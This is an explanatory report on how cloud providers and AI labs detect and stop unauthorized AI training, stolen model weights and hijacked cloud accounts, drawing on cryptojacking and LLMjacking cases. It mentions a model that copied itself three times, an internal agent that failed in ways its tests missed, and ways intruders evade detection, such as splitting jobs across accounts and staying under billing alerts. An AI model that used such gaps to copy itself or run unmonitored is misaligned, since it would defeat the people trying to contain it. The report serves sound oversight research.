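# Detecting and stopping unauthorized AI computing: how fast cloud providers and AI labs notice

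## What has to be noticed, and how fast

Unauthorized AI computing is the training or running of an AI model without permission from the owner of the computers or the model. Companies have always had to watch for misuse of their machines, but AI has made this a policy question as well, because some plans for containing dangerous AI assume that somebody would notice a secret training run, or a stolen model running on rented computers, soon enough to shut it down. How quickly somebody must notice, and who can, depend a great deal on the kind of unauthorized computing.

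An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, and inference is running the finished model to get outputs. An unauthorized run can be either one. Both use compute, meaning specialized chips and time on them. Data centers full of these chips are expensive, so many AI developers rent from a cloud provider, a company that rents out its computers, including AI chips, over a network. The customer account that rents them is called a tenant.

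### After prevention has failed

Passwords, locked server rooms and staff vetting are meant to prevent unauthorized runs. A containment layer is useful only once someone has got past these safeguards, when it limits the damage.

Compute is a tempting place to put such a layer. Running ten thousand chips draws a lot of power, fills network links and runs up a bill, and providers already keep records of all three. Providers can also stop a run by cutting off a particular account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud providers could do for AI regulators, rates this as highly feasible, since providers control their own hardware and already do this routinely.

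The timing is in doubt. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treat detection, escalation and containment as separate problems and find gaps in each. They warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also find no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so the response could be delayed even if detection is timely.

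### Four events, three observers

"Unauthorized run" lumps together events that have little in common for the person trying to catch them:

- An outsider gets into a tenant's account and rents chips at the tenant's expense. Cryptocurrency mining on stolen cloud accounts is the best-documented analogy.
- An insider at an AI lab misuses the lab's own machines. The insider may be an employee or an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with access to software tools.
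- A paying customer trains a model that the law or the provider's terms forbid. The account is genuine and the bill gets paid, so there is no victim to complain.
- A copied model runs somewhere else, on computers that the lab which made it does not control.

The insider case has already occurred with AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored partial access.

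Three parties might notice any of this: the cloud provider, the account holder and the lab. Each has a different view.

Cloud providers see more of the computing than anyone else, but in the least detail. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they typically hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, as well as the type of hardware each customer rents and for how many hours. Providers also collect telemetry, meaning routine machine readings such as power draw, chip utilization and network traffic. Customers can fake much of the identity information, but the billing data on hardware and hours is more reliable because they would find it very hard or impossible to alter.

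Providers do not normally see the work their customers run. The *Data Privacy FAQs* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, define customer content to include software, data and computational results, and AWS commits not to access any of it without the customer's agreement. That leaves workload classification, which means inferring from telemetry what kind of work a chip is doing, without reading the customer's data. Heim and colleagues judged this likely feasible for large-scale training and inference, but judged it impossible to tell, without the customer's code or data, which model is running. A provider might therefore learn that a customer is running a very large model without knowing that the model was stolen.

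Account holders can look deeper, but only into their own accounts and only if they choose to. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among tenants. A customer who rents a bare server is responsible for its operating system, applications and firewall settings. Some threat detection also depends on the customer, who must turn on an extra feature before AWS's GuardDuty service can monitor running programs more closely.

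Unusual charges can also reveal unauthorized use. AWS offers a tool that checks for them about three times a day, though AWS warns that an anomaly can take up to 24 hours to appear. The tool needs ten days of history on a newly subscribed service before it can flag anything, so it is a poor guard against sudden spending on a service the customer has never used. It also excludes third-party products bought through Amazon's marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models, so customers must set up a separate budget alert for those. Neither the tool nor the budget alerts help with the forbidden training run, where the account holder is the culprit.

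A lab can see the most on its own machines. It can know which employee started a job and which model the job uses, and it can read what its agents do. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026), a trade-news item, OpenAI uses one of its models to check the actions and written reasoning of its internal coding agents. But once a copy of a model is running on someone else's chips, the lab gets no telemetry from them.

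### The cost of each hour

It helps to cut the delay into three pieces. Time to alert runs from the start of the activity to the first automatic or human warning. Time to recognition runs from that warning to the moment someone understands what is happening. Time to stop runs from recognition to the shutdown. For a run that keeps a steady number of chips busy,

compute lost = number of chips × (time to alert + time to recognition + time to stop).

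Suppose an intruder starts using 1,000 chips. An alarm goes off after 2 hours, staff take another 10 to work out what it means, and shutting everything down takes 1 more. The loss is 1,000 × 13, or 13,000 chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for one common AI chip. At that price, the loss is worth $19,500 to $39,000.

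In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detector twice as fast would save 1,000 chip-hours, while staff who understood the alarm twice as fast would save 5,000. Faster understanding would also save more than faster detection in any other case where the warning comes quickly and then sits in a queue.

Real figures for all three intervals are scarce. The closest to a standard measure is "dwell time", how long an intruder is in a victim's systems before being detected, which the security firm Mandiant publishes each year. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's investigations during 2025, gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Dwell time is closest to time to alert, but it probably includes some recognition too, since an alert that nobody read is unlikely to count as detection.

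These are intrusions of every kind, and most would have put far less strain on the machines than AI training does, so an AI run might be noticed sooner. However, Mandiant found that victims spotted the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%. In the remaining 14%, the attackers told them, as extortionists do, but someone secretly training a model would have no reason to.

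### Weeks for a training run, hours for a copy

Whether a delay of 13 hours or 14 days matters depends on how long the activity takes. A training run of 10^26 operations (the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform) is large, though Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips would finish a 10^26-operation run in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and 10,000 chips would take about 290 days.

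That speed is reasonable for NVIDIA's H100, which many clusters still use. In NVIDIA's *Performance* tables, the H100's benchmark results range from about 1.2×10^14 to 7.8×10^14, depending on the model and the number format. Denain and Wu assume less for the H800, a version with slower links between chips; their figures work out to roughly 1.5×10^14 to 3.5×10^14. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced 1.648×10^15 per chip on its newer GB300 system, about four times the working figure.

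| Useful operations per second per chip | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10^14 (H800, low estimate) | about 770 days | about 77 days |
| 4×10^14 (H100, working figure) | about 290 days | about 29 days |
| 1.648×10^15 (GB300 record) | about 70 days | about 7 days |

The bottom row is a rough estimate. NVIDIA set the record on 256 chips and reported almost no loss of speed at 1,024, but speed could drop at 100,000, which is nearly 100 times as many. On the other hand, some simpler model designs run at twice the record speed in NVIDIA's own tables.

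The slowest combinations are also unlikely in practice. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer who waited would get better chips and methods. A 290-day run is slightly longer than that, though someone who cannot get more chips may have to accept it anyway.

Mandiant's 14 days would cover about 5% of the table's training run on 10,000 H100s and almost half of it on 100,000. On 100,000 of the newest chips, the run would have finished a week earlier. Noticing a big training run within days is still good enough for most of the table, but this is becoming less true with each generation of hardware. A 13-hour response would work well in every case, since even the 7-day run would be less than 8% complete, provided that whoever stops the run also keeps the partly trained weights from being taken.

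Unauthorized copying of a model has to be noticed before the transfer finishes, because the damage is done when the file arrives. Alibaba's largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) has 2.4 trillion parameters, or individual weights, according to NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* page. At one byte per parameter, the file is 2.4 terabytes and takes a little over five hours to send at one gigabit per second. Smaller models transfer faster. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on deliberately weak machines in which a small model produced three successive working copies of itself in 2 hours 41 minutes.

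The formula for compute lost does not show how quickly a theft of weights must be caught, because copying them takes hardly any chip-hours and switching off one machine does not bring them back. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that a dangerous model small enough for an unmonitored cluster could become effectively impossible to keep from running. It adds that even if only a few people held the weights, verifying that they had made no further copies would be extremely difficult. The theft therefore has to be detected and stopped before the transfer ends, within hours. After that, defenders would have to search for running copies, with no obvious end date.

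### Unusual is not the same as unauthorized

Suppose the detector correctly reports that 5,000 chips are training a large model. Training is a normal use of AI chips, and telemetry doesn't show whether this run was authorized, so someone still has to find that out.

Ordinary cloud security already has this problem, because the same traffic can trigger the same alert whether or not the customer authorized it. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*, the manual for alerts about rented servers, includes an alert for a server that contacts an address linked to cryptocurrency. If the customer mines cryptocurrency on purpose, AWS recommends a rule to suppress the alert. If the customer knows nothing about the activity, AWS advises treating the server as probably compromised. Another alert fires when a server sends far more data to some destination than it ever has before, which could mean theft or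 a new backup system.

Permission is recorded elsewhere, and where depends on the event. When an account is stolen, its owner can confirm in one phone call that they didn't authorize the use. Inside a lab, someone has to ask a manager or check a list of approved jobs, and an unapproved job can blend in with the many approved ones that also look odd. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over somewhat later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work.

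To recognize a forbidden training run, the provider has to know who the customer really is and whether that customer is allowed to do it. This is why there are proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) rules, borrowed from banking, which would require providers to verify who their customers are. Even then, a customer might use compute structuring, which means splitting one large job among accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold and no single provider sees anything large enough to ask about. The copied model is even harder to recognize, because the lab knows that nobody outside has permission to run it but cannot see the chips, while the provider has telemetry from the chips but cannot tell which model is on them.

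A detector's false-alarm rate, the share of permitted activity that it wrongly flags, matters as much as its speed. If a provider has 10,000 permitted AI jobs a month and one unauthorized run, a detector that never misses but wrongly flags 1% of the permitted jobs will produce about 101 alerts, 100 of them false. Staff have to check each alert with the customer, and the unauthorized run continues until they reach it.

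## Stolen cloud accounts used to mine cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency miners earn newly issued coins by running trial-and-error calculations, so an intruder who takes over a cloud account can start making money from it within minutes. Security firms call this cryptojacking. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) describes research by the security firm CrowdStrike, covering the year to June 2026, that found a 171% increase in financially motivated crime aimed at cloud systems. The targets included mining capacity and access to AI models.

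### Ten minutes from first access to mining

AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. The intruder used stolen login credentials that gave nearly full control over the victims' accounts, and did not need to exploit a flaw in Amazon's systems. Miners were running within 10 minutes of first access.

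The attackers automated most of the work with a script. It looked up how many machines each account could rent, checked the account's permissions with trial requests that launched nothing, and then began renting. It set up dozens of clusters, and in some attacks more than 50, on Amazon's container service, which runs packaged programs without requiring customers to manage a server. It also created 14 scaling groups on the ordinary server-rental service. A scaling group is a setting that makes Amazon automatically keep a certain number of machines running. The script requested 20 machines for each group and allowed up to 999.

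That makes 280 machines at the start and 13,986 at the maximum. The maximum is mostly theoretical, because Amazon sets a quota on how much each account can rent, and the intruder reached it. Once the scaling groups had taken all they could, the script rented machines directly to use up the remaining quota. The quota probably limited the damage in the first hour more than any alarm did, since it applies whether or not anyone has noticed the intrusion.

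Some of the groups requested machines with GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and other machine-learning hardware, at Amazon's discounted rates for spare capacity. Others requested ordinary processors at full price. An intruder who wanted to train a model would target the same GPU machines.

The intruder also turned on Amazon's setting to prevent accidental deletion, so victims had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. This is a small nuisance for someone who knows about the setting, but a clean-up script that doesn't check for it may fail altogether. Removing the miners did not end the intrusion, because the intruder left behind a publicly reachable function and a new user with permission to send email, apparently for phishing.

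AWS doesn't say how long the mining lasted. It writes that it "quickly alerted" customers but doesn't give the time to alert, time to recognition or time to stop. The only interval it publishes is the intruder's 10 minutes. With 280 machines running, a total delay of one hour would use 280 machine-hours and a delay of one day would use 6,720, and AWS doesn't say which is closer to the truth. It also doesn't say how many victims there were. The intruder's mining package, uploaded four days before the campaign began, had over 100,000 downloads from Docker Hub, a public library of such packages, but many of those could have come from the same few accounts because each new machine fetched its own copy.

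### What gave the miners away

Several kinds of evidence pointed to the campaign, and they become available at different moments.

The earliest signals came from activity in the account itself. Amazon's GuardDuty service, which learns how each customer normally behaves, flagged the use of credentials from an unfamiliar network and location. It also flagged actions that were out of character for the account, such as creating new roles and large groups of machines. These signals can appear before any mining starts. AWS also suggests that customers who never make trial requests set an alarm for them. But because the miners were running within 10 minutes, an early warning helps only if a program acts on it or someone happens to be watching.

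Almost all miners connect to a mining pool, a service that splits the calculation among miners and divides the reward, because a lone miner has little chance of earning anything. GuardDuty compares each machine's traffic with lists of known pool addresses. This campaign used three pool addresses under a single domain name. The check takes little computation and doesn't require reading the customer's data, but it only works if the pool is on the list.

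GuardDuty can also recognize a mining program while it runs on the machine, but only for customers who turned on the closer monitoring beforehand.

A newer GuardDuty feature can link these clues into a single alert with the highest severity. An odd login or a strange network connection may not get much attention on its own. Amazon launched the version for groups of rented servers at its re:Invent conference in December 2025, about a month after the campaign began, so victims presumably had to connect the clues themselves in the first weeks.

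Amazon's engineers first identified the campaign by finding similar techniques in many customers' accounts. Unlike any single customer, the provider can see that several unrelated companies have suddenly created machine groups with the same naming pattern, which is hard to explain innocently. But this method can't detect a campaign until it has hit several customers.

### Keys left out as bait

Researchers can time intrusions more accurately by leaking credentials on purpose, since they know exactly when the leak happened. *CloudKeys in the Air* reports a 2023 experiment by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team published working AWS keys, credentials that let a program act on a customer's account, on the code-sharing site GitHub. An intruder found and used them within five minutes.

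Amazon was faster, quarantining these keys within two minutes of the leak. GitHub scans for leaked keys and notifies Amazon. The quarantine prevents anyone from using a key to rent servers, among other things. In the published timeline, the intruder first acted just under four minutes after the quarantine took effect, too late to mine.

The researchers removed the quarantine to see what would have happened without it. The intruder's script then sent more than 400 requests to Amazon's data centers around the world in seven minutes and rented large servers for mining.

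Amazon's two-minute response was very fast, but it came from finding a publicly exposed key, not from detecting any computing. This method does not work when a key leaks somewhere that nobody scans, which seems to happen often. Unit 42 watched the intruder's account at the mining pool from August 30 to October 6, 2023, and counted 474 separate miners, each probably a rented Amazon server. Its researchers believe the operation had been running since at least December 2020.

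### How long before someone notices

Other published figures are easy to misread because they measure different intervals. Google has released some of the most useful ones. The Hacker News (2021) summarized an early set, which covered 50 compromised machines on Google's cloud. Intruders had used 86% of them for mining. SC Magazine also reported how soon the mining software appeared. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) provides more recent figures.

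| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Within 22 seconds, in 58% of cases (SC Magazine, on Google's 2021 data) | Intruder breaks in | Mining software downloaded |
| Within 5 minutes (Unit 42, 2023) | Keys leak | Intruder uses them |
| Within 10 minutes (AWS, 2025) | Intruder gets in | Miners running |
| Under 1 hour (Google Cloud, 2025) | Customer creates a machine | Intruder installs a miner or other malware |
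| About 48 hours (Google Cloud, 2025) | Software flaw becomes public | Intruders use it to install miners |
| Under 60 minutes (Google Cloud, one case) | Investigation of a mining alert begins | Machine isolated |
| 3 days (Google Cloud, one case) | Intruder gets in | Victim notices |
| 14 days, median (Mandiant, 2025) | Intruder gets in | Someone detects the intrusion |

Most of these figures measure how fast intruders work. The increase in Google's figures from seconds in 2021 to an hour in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that intruders slowed down, because the 2025 figure includes the time between the customer creating the machine and an intruder finding it. Google concluded in 2021 that a person could hardly ever step in soon enough, and recommended automatic responses.

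Only the 60-minute figure measures how quickly defenders dealt with miners. The machine in that case belonged to a company in Google's corporate group and ran Ray, software for spreading AI jobs and other heavy work over many computers. Google's standard abuse detection raised a mining alert after the machine showed high processor use and contacted known mining pools. The investigators already had permission to examine the machine, so automatic tools copied the disk and identified the miner immediately. AI agents then ruled out common ways of breaking in, such as weak passwords. Engineers confirmed the cause and isolated the machine. Google Cloud says the same work used to take days and its engineers had never investigated Ray before.

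That hour covers both time to recognition and time to stop, which is excellent, but the conditions were favorable because Google could cut off a test machine without hurting customers. For machines that run a live service, Google advises getting human approval first, since shutting down the wrong one can do as much harm as the attack. It also warns that scaling groups can automatically undo a containment step, which would return the compromised machine to service.

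Time to alert varies far more. Google estimates that discovery is nearly immediate with strong monitoring but takes days to months without it, when it depends on the project's owner noticing and reporting a problem. Even conspicuous attacks can last for days. In the three-day case in the table, the intruder destroyed working servers and made the victim's private code public.

Mandiant's 14-day median is the best-known figure and probably the least relevant to mining. It covers what the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) calls targeted attack activity, in which the intruder picks a victim and usually wants its data or a ransom. When Google Cloud sorted Mandiant's cloud cases from late 2025 by the intruder's goal, data theft accounted for 73%, and mining had no category of its own. Companies seldom hire outside investigators over a mining bill. The median also combines quick crimes with very slow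 ones. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT staff under false identities.

These slow cases are a warning for AI, since anyone secretly training a model would want to stay hidden, as a spy does. Detection has improved a great deal overall, and Fixed Intel gives Mandiant's median for 2015 as 146 days. But an intruder who puts stealth first can still expect to go undetected for months. Some miners do too. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions a mining operation named WatchDog that went undetected for two years.

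### How well detectors work in tests

Academic researchers have built many mining detectors, and most have impressive reported scores. CryptoGuard, built by Park and colleagues, monitors the requests that programs make to the operating system. It first looks for suspicious machines and then for the suspicious program on each one, which takes about 85 seconds in total. On 123 real samples of mining malware, the two stages reached average F1 scores of 96% and 92%. An F1 score is high only if a detector catches most of the mining and most of its alerts are correct.

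Heavy processor use is the obvious sign of mining, so some miners deliberately run slowly. An earlier detector based only on processor use scored 98% when miners took half or more of the processor, but 33% when they took a quarter or less. CryptoGuard stayed at about 98% throughout.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from these numbers. For the stage that checks whole machines, Park and colleagues trained the detector on the first part of each five-minute recording and tested it on the last part, so it was tested on malware it had already seen in training. The legitimate programs were web servers and databases, and none of them did any AI work, so we don't know how often CryptoGuard would mistake a training run for a miner.

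Network traffic can also reveal mining. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that encryption hides the content of a miner's messages but not their timing or size. Over half of the data packets in mining traffic were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% in normal traffic. A classifier trained on such patterns reached an F1 score of 0.99 on test data with about as much mining as normal traffic. Real networks carry far less mining, so a larger share of alerts would be false.

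To reduce false positives, CryptoCatch contacts each address its classifier flags, pretends to be a miner and checks whether a mining pool answers. This worked for 147 of 149 known pool addresses. Shi and colleagues say it brings false positives below 5%, from about 30% for typical detectors. AI training has no equivalent check, because there is no outside party to contact who would confirm the suspicion.

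GPUs matter most for AI, but few researchers have studied mining on them. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) found that miners kept the GPU busy about 92% of the time, with very little variation, and filled nearly all of its memory. Games and 3D-design software used the GPU less evenly. A detector that looked for steady, heavy use caught 8 of 10 mining set-ups and wrongly flagged 1 of 5 legitimate programs. The two set-ups it missed kept varying their GPU use.

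Those percentages are very rough because they come from only 15 tests. The false alarm is still informative, because the program was a benchmark, which is designed to work a chip hard, and training a large model also works a chip hard. Tanana leaves open whether the method could find a miner on a machine that was also training an AI model.

Tanana also describes two earlier GPU detectors with much better results. One combined CPU and GPU readings and found 99.86% of miners. The other used a magnetic sensor near the chip and caught more than 98%, with a false alarm rate under 0.7%. An intruder who controls the computer cannot tamper with a separate sensor, but a data center would have to install one next to every machine, which would be a lot of work.

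In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) give good reasons to be cautious about scores like these. Nobody has published a dataset of real mining in the cloud, so they tested six standard methods on traffic between internet-connected devices and on an old collection of network attacks instead. One method reached 99.996% accuracy on the device data, but only because the attacks had happened in blocks and the timestamps revealed them. Without the timestamps and similar clues, its F1 score for attacks was just 0.59.

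At that point, five of the six methods still caught about 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of normal events. But because there were 35 normal events for each attack, about 57% of the alerts were false. That share would be higher in a large cloud, where unauthorized jobs are much rarer. The sixth method raised almost no false alarms but missed 28% of the attacks.

Chakravorty and Elsayed also used the network-attack data to test the methods on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Accuracy dropped from above 99.5% to between 77% and 80%, and the methods missed at least about a third of the attacks. This suggests that a mining detector may work poorly on unauthorized AI training runs, which would also be unfamiliar to it.

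### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of the evidence from mining also applies to unauthorized AI computing, because several defenses protect the account regardless of what the intruder runs on it. An intruder who takes over a customer's account to run AI instead of a miner still logs in from an unusual place, and the account still behaves oddly. Amazon quarantines leaked keys regardless of what the thief planned to do with them. Quotas would stop an intruder from using too much computing for AI, just as they do for mining.

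The signals specific to mining do not carry over to detecting unauthorized AI training or inference. A miner has to contact a pool to get paid, and providers can list the pools. Training and inference move data in and results out, as does most other cloud work. A mining program on a company's server is suspicious in itself, but the standard software for training models is legitimately installed on thousands of machines. Chakravorty and Elsayed list model training among the legitimate jobs that miners imitate to avoid attention.

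Miners also have good reason to take as many machines as they can at once. Each extra machine earns a bit more, the account will probably be lost within a day, and losing a machine sets them back very little. But taking so many machines at once sets off alarms and runs up a bill that billing alerts may catch. Someone who wants a trained model gets nothing from an account that lasts only a day, so they have much more reason to be patient and take fewer machines.

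Patience helps an attacker only up to a point. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 10,000 H100 chips busy for most of a year. It is hard to imagine that the owner of an account with a quota that large would never look at the bill. The mining record is therefore fairly reassuring about very large runs on stolen accounts, but it is much less informative about a small training run or a copied model that needs only a few machines.

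Little about detecting stolen accounts applies to a paying customer who trains a forbidden model, because that customer's account isn't stolen. Amazon's engineers spotted the November campaign because one intruder had attacked many accounts in the same way. A customer who breaks the rules once doesn't create a pattern like that.

### The cases nobody caught

All of these figures come from cases that somebody caught. Amazon and Google describe campaigns they detected, and the malware that Park and colleagues tested was already in a public collection. Mandiant's median excludes intrusions that remain undiscovered, so it can be far lower than the true median. Suppose victims eventually discover 60 of 100 intrusions, with a median of 14 days. If the other 40 are never found, the median for all 100 is the time of the 50th-fastest discovery, which is near the slow end of the 60 and could easily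 be months.

Decoys avoid part of this problem, because the researchers see everything that happens in the trap. But intruders learn to recognize traps. The intruder that Unit 42 studied appeared to keep a list of accounts that leaked keys too often and to ignore them. One of Unit 42's own accounts ended up on the list, so the team had to build a system that created a new, random-looking account for each attempt. The experiment therefore measured an intruder who avoided obvious decoys but not these, and its data don't include anyone more careful.

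Published figures can also overstate how long intrusions last, because they rarely include attempts that are stopped quickly. When Amazon quarantines a leaked key in two minutes, no mining takes place, and the customer loses nothing and has no reason to hire Mandiant to investigate. The typical attempt on a cloud account may therefore end much sooner than the figures suggest. Providers could settle the question by publishing how long each mining case ran before they stopped it, including those that lasted only minutes.

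## Stolen access to AI models and AI chips

An intruder who takes over a cloud account can use it to mine cryptocurrency. Many accounts can also send requests to AI models that the provider hosts, and the provider bills for these by the token (a word or part of one). In 2024 the security firm Sysdig named the theft of this access LLMjacking, after large language models. The thief uses the model at the customer's expense but never gets the weights. Some thieves also rent AI chips on the same account.

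Sysdig sells software that detects such intrusions, and most public reports of LLMjacking come from security firms that sell similar products. Court records and the cloud providers' own manuals are better evidence, but there are few of them.

### A market in stolen keys

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes the case that gave the practice its name. Intruders stole cloud credentials from a system with a known software flaw. They had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. At this stage they only checked which models each set of credentials could reach and how much use it allowed.

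Sysdig's researchers noticed the activity themselves from test requests recorded in the account's activity log. Brucato doesn't say how long it took to raise an alert or stop the activity.

The script also referred to a relay program that can pass many people's requests through a pool of accounts without revealing the credentials. Sysdig took this as a sign that the thieves meant to sell access. Demand seems to have grown quickly, since Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports a tenfold increase in model requests during July 2024.

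### Less than two hours in November 2025

A later intrusion went after both models and chips. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstructed it from the victim's Amazon activity logs. The intruder found working credentials in publicly readable storage on November 28, 2025, and the clock starts there:

| Time since the theft | What the intruder did |
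|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Gained administrator rights |
| 11 minutes | Created a new administrator account |
| 58 minutes | Began using AI models, 13 times in all |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | Tried to rent GPU machines |
| 1 hour 51 minutes | Lost access |

The intruder tried five times to start one of Amazon's larger GPU machines and failed each time because Amazon had none available. The intruder did manage to start a smaller machine, which had eight of NVIDIA's older A100 chips and cost $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes for reasons Sysdig couldn't determine.

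The intruder left behind a script that would have set up a similar machine to train a model. An AI model probably wrote it, since the script tried to fetch training code from an address that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark think the intruder may have wanted either to train something or to resell the chips.

Eight chips are far too few for a large training run. Even at the speed assumed earlier for the newer H100, they would need almost 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. But the machine had 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold a model of nearly 300 billion parameters at one byte each. An intruder who had copied a model of that size could run it on a single rented machine.

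Somebody ended the intrusion after 111 minutes, which is fast compared with most published cases. Brucato and Clark don't say who ended it or what the first alert was, so we can't divide the 111 minutes into time to alert, time to recognition and time to stop. They do name several signals that were available, including that the intruder looked up resources all over the account and used models that nobody in the company normally used.

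### Microsoft's case against a group of resellers

The best-documented case comes from a lawsuit. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses a group of stealing API keys (strings of characters that let a program use a paid service) from several customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group allegedly built tools around the keys and sold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities, among other things. These are one side's allegations, but the complaint gives dates, which security reports often leave out.

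Microsoft discovered the misuse itself in late July 2024, when it noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate images it prohibits. The obvious explanation was that some customers were breaking the rules, until an investigation showed that thieves had stolen the keys.

The complaint also describes how Microsoft looks for abuse of this service. Software classifies the requests and results, then looks for patterns such as how often a customer's requests are harmful. Authorized employees can review whatever the software flags. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed enough abuse, and usually lets the customer explain before it takes action. This delays the response when the customer is responsible, but when someone has stolen the customer's access, the explanation may be how Microsoft learns of the theft.

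It is unknown how long the misuse went on before Microsoft noticed it. The earliest misuse in the complaint dates from July 26, and if the group started that day, Microsoft noticed within five days. But the complaint also says that the scheme began at some point before July and that further evidence of earlier fraud is expected. Microsoft keeps requests and results for up to 30 days, so records of earlier misuse may already have been deleted.

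Stopping the group took longer. Masada, a Microsoft lawyer, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company revoked the group's access upon discovery. But the complaint describes misuse until at least September 17, about seven weeks after the discovery, and says it ended because the customers' keys were replaced. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft replaced stolen keys as it found them while the group kept using others.

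Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court order let it seize a website that the group relied on. The group kept communicating until at least January 2025, according to the complaint. About seven months after the first discovery, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of the people involved, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

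| Case | Who noticed | Signal | Time to alert | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, 2024 | Sysdig's researchers | Requests testing which models the credentials could reach | Not published | Not published |
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published (access ended 111 minutes after the theft) |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Microsoft | Prohibited images made with customers' keys | Not published | About seven weeks or more after discovery |

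### When the stolen work looks normal

Microsoft's complaint lists three people who used the stolen access but don't seem to have made anything that broke the company's content rules. A filter for harmful images would have had nothing to flag. If all the group's customers had behaved like these three, Microsoft might have learned of the theft much later, perhaps only when a victim questioned a bill.

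Most stolen use of AI models may look like normal use. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig found in 2024 that most stolen requests were for role-playing conversations. These requests have no telltale sign like a cryptocurrency miner's contact with a mining pool. Someone with a stolen key sends requests to a model and gets answers back, just as the real customer does.

This makes LLMjacking a better guide than mining to how hard it would be to notice people using a copied model on rented chips, because they would also be sending requests and reading answers. But Microsoft had advantages that a provider renting out the chips would lack. It hosted the model, so its software could check requests and answers, and it could cut off a thief by replacing a key.

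A stolen account also has a history, so sudden requests for models the customer hasn't used before look odd. A new account opened to run a copied model has no past use to compare with, but identity checks at sign-up might catch the person opening it. Those checks don't stop a thief who uses a genuine customer's account.

### Waiting for the bill

If nobody notices the unauthorized use, the victim may still notice the cost. This is usually the slowest common warning sign, because providers need time to turn usage into charges and then decide whether they are unusual.

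Amazon's cost-anomaly tool, which can run a day behind, used to compare the current, unfinished day with the totals for full past days, so a theft could look normal until enough of the day had passed. In November 2025, Amazon changed the tool to compare the latest 24 hours with the same hours on previous days, which also prevents false alarms about accounts that are always busier in the morning (AWS, 2025).

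Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, takes longer. Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* explains that Azure forecasts each day's usage from the previous 60 days and runs its check 36 hours after the day ends. A theft that begins just after midnight therefore goes unchecked for 60 hours. If a theft begins just before midnight, the first check comes after 36 hours, but it covers a day with very little stolen usage, so the first useful check is probably a day later.

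Google Cloud usually reports actual costs within a day but sometimes takes longer. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes a faster alert that Google introduced for some AI services in July 2026. The alert learns each project's normal daily costs from its history and uses preliminary figures, so it can go off before the actual costs are available. Nambi, a product manager at Google, doesn't say how many hours this saves.

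Even a fast alert misses theft that is too small to count as unusual. By default, AWS's cost tools send new users a daily email, and only when spending is more than $100 and more than 40% above the expected amount. The GPU machine from the November intrusion would have cost about $786 for a full day. That would trigger the email for a customer who normally spends $1,000 a day on rented servers (a 79% increase), but not for one who spends $10,000 a day (less than 8%). The machine actually ran for five minutes and cost about $2.73, too little to trigger the alert in an account of any size.

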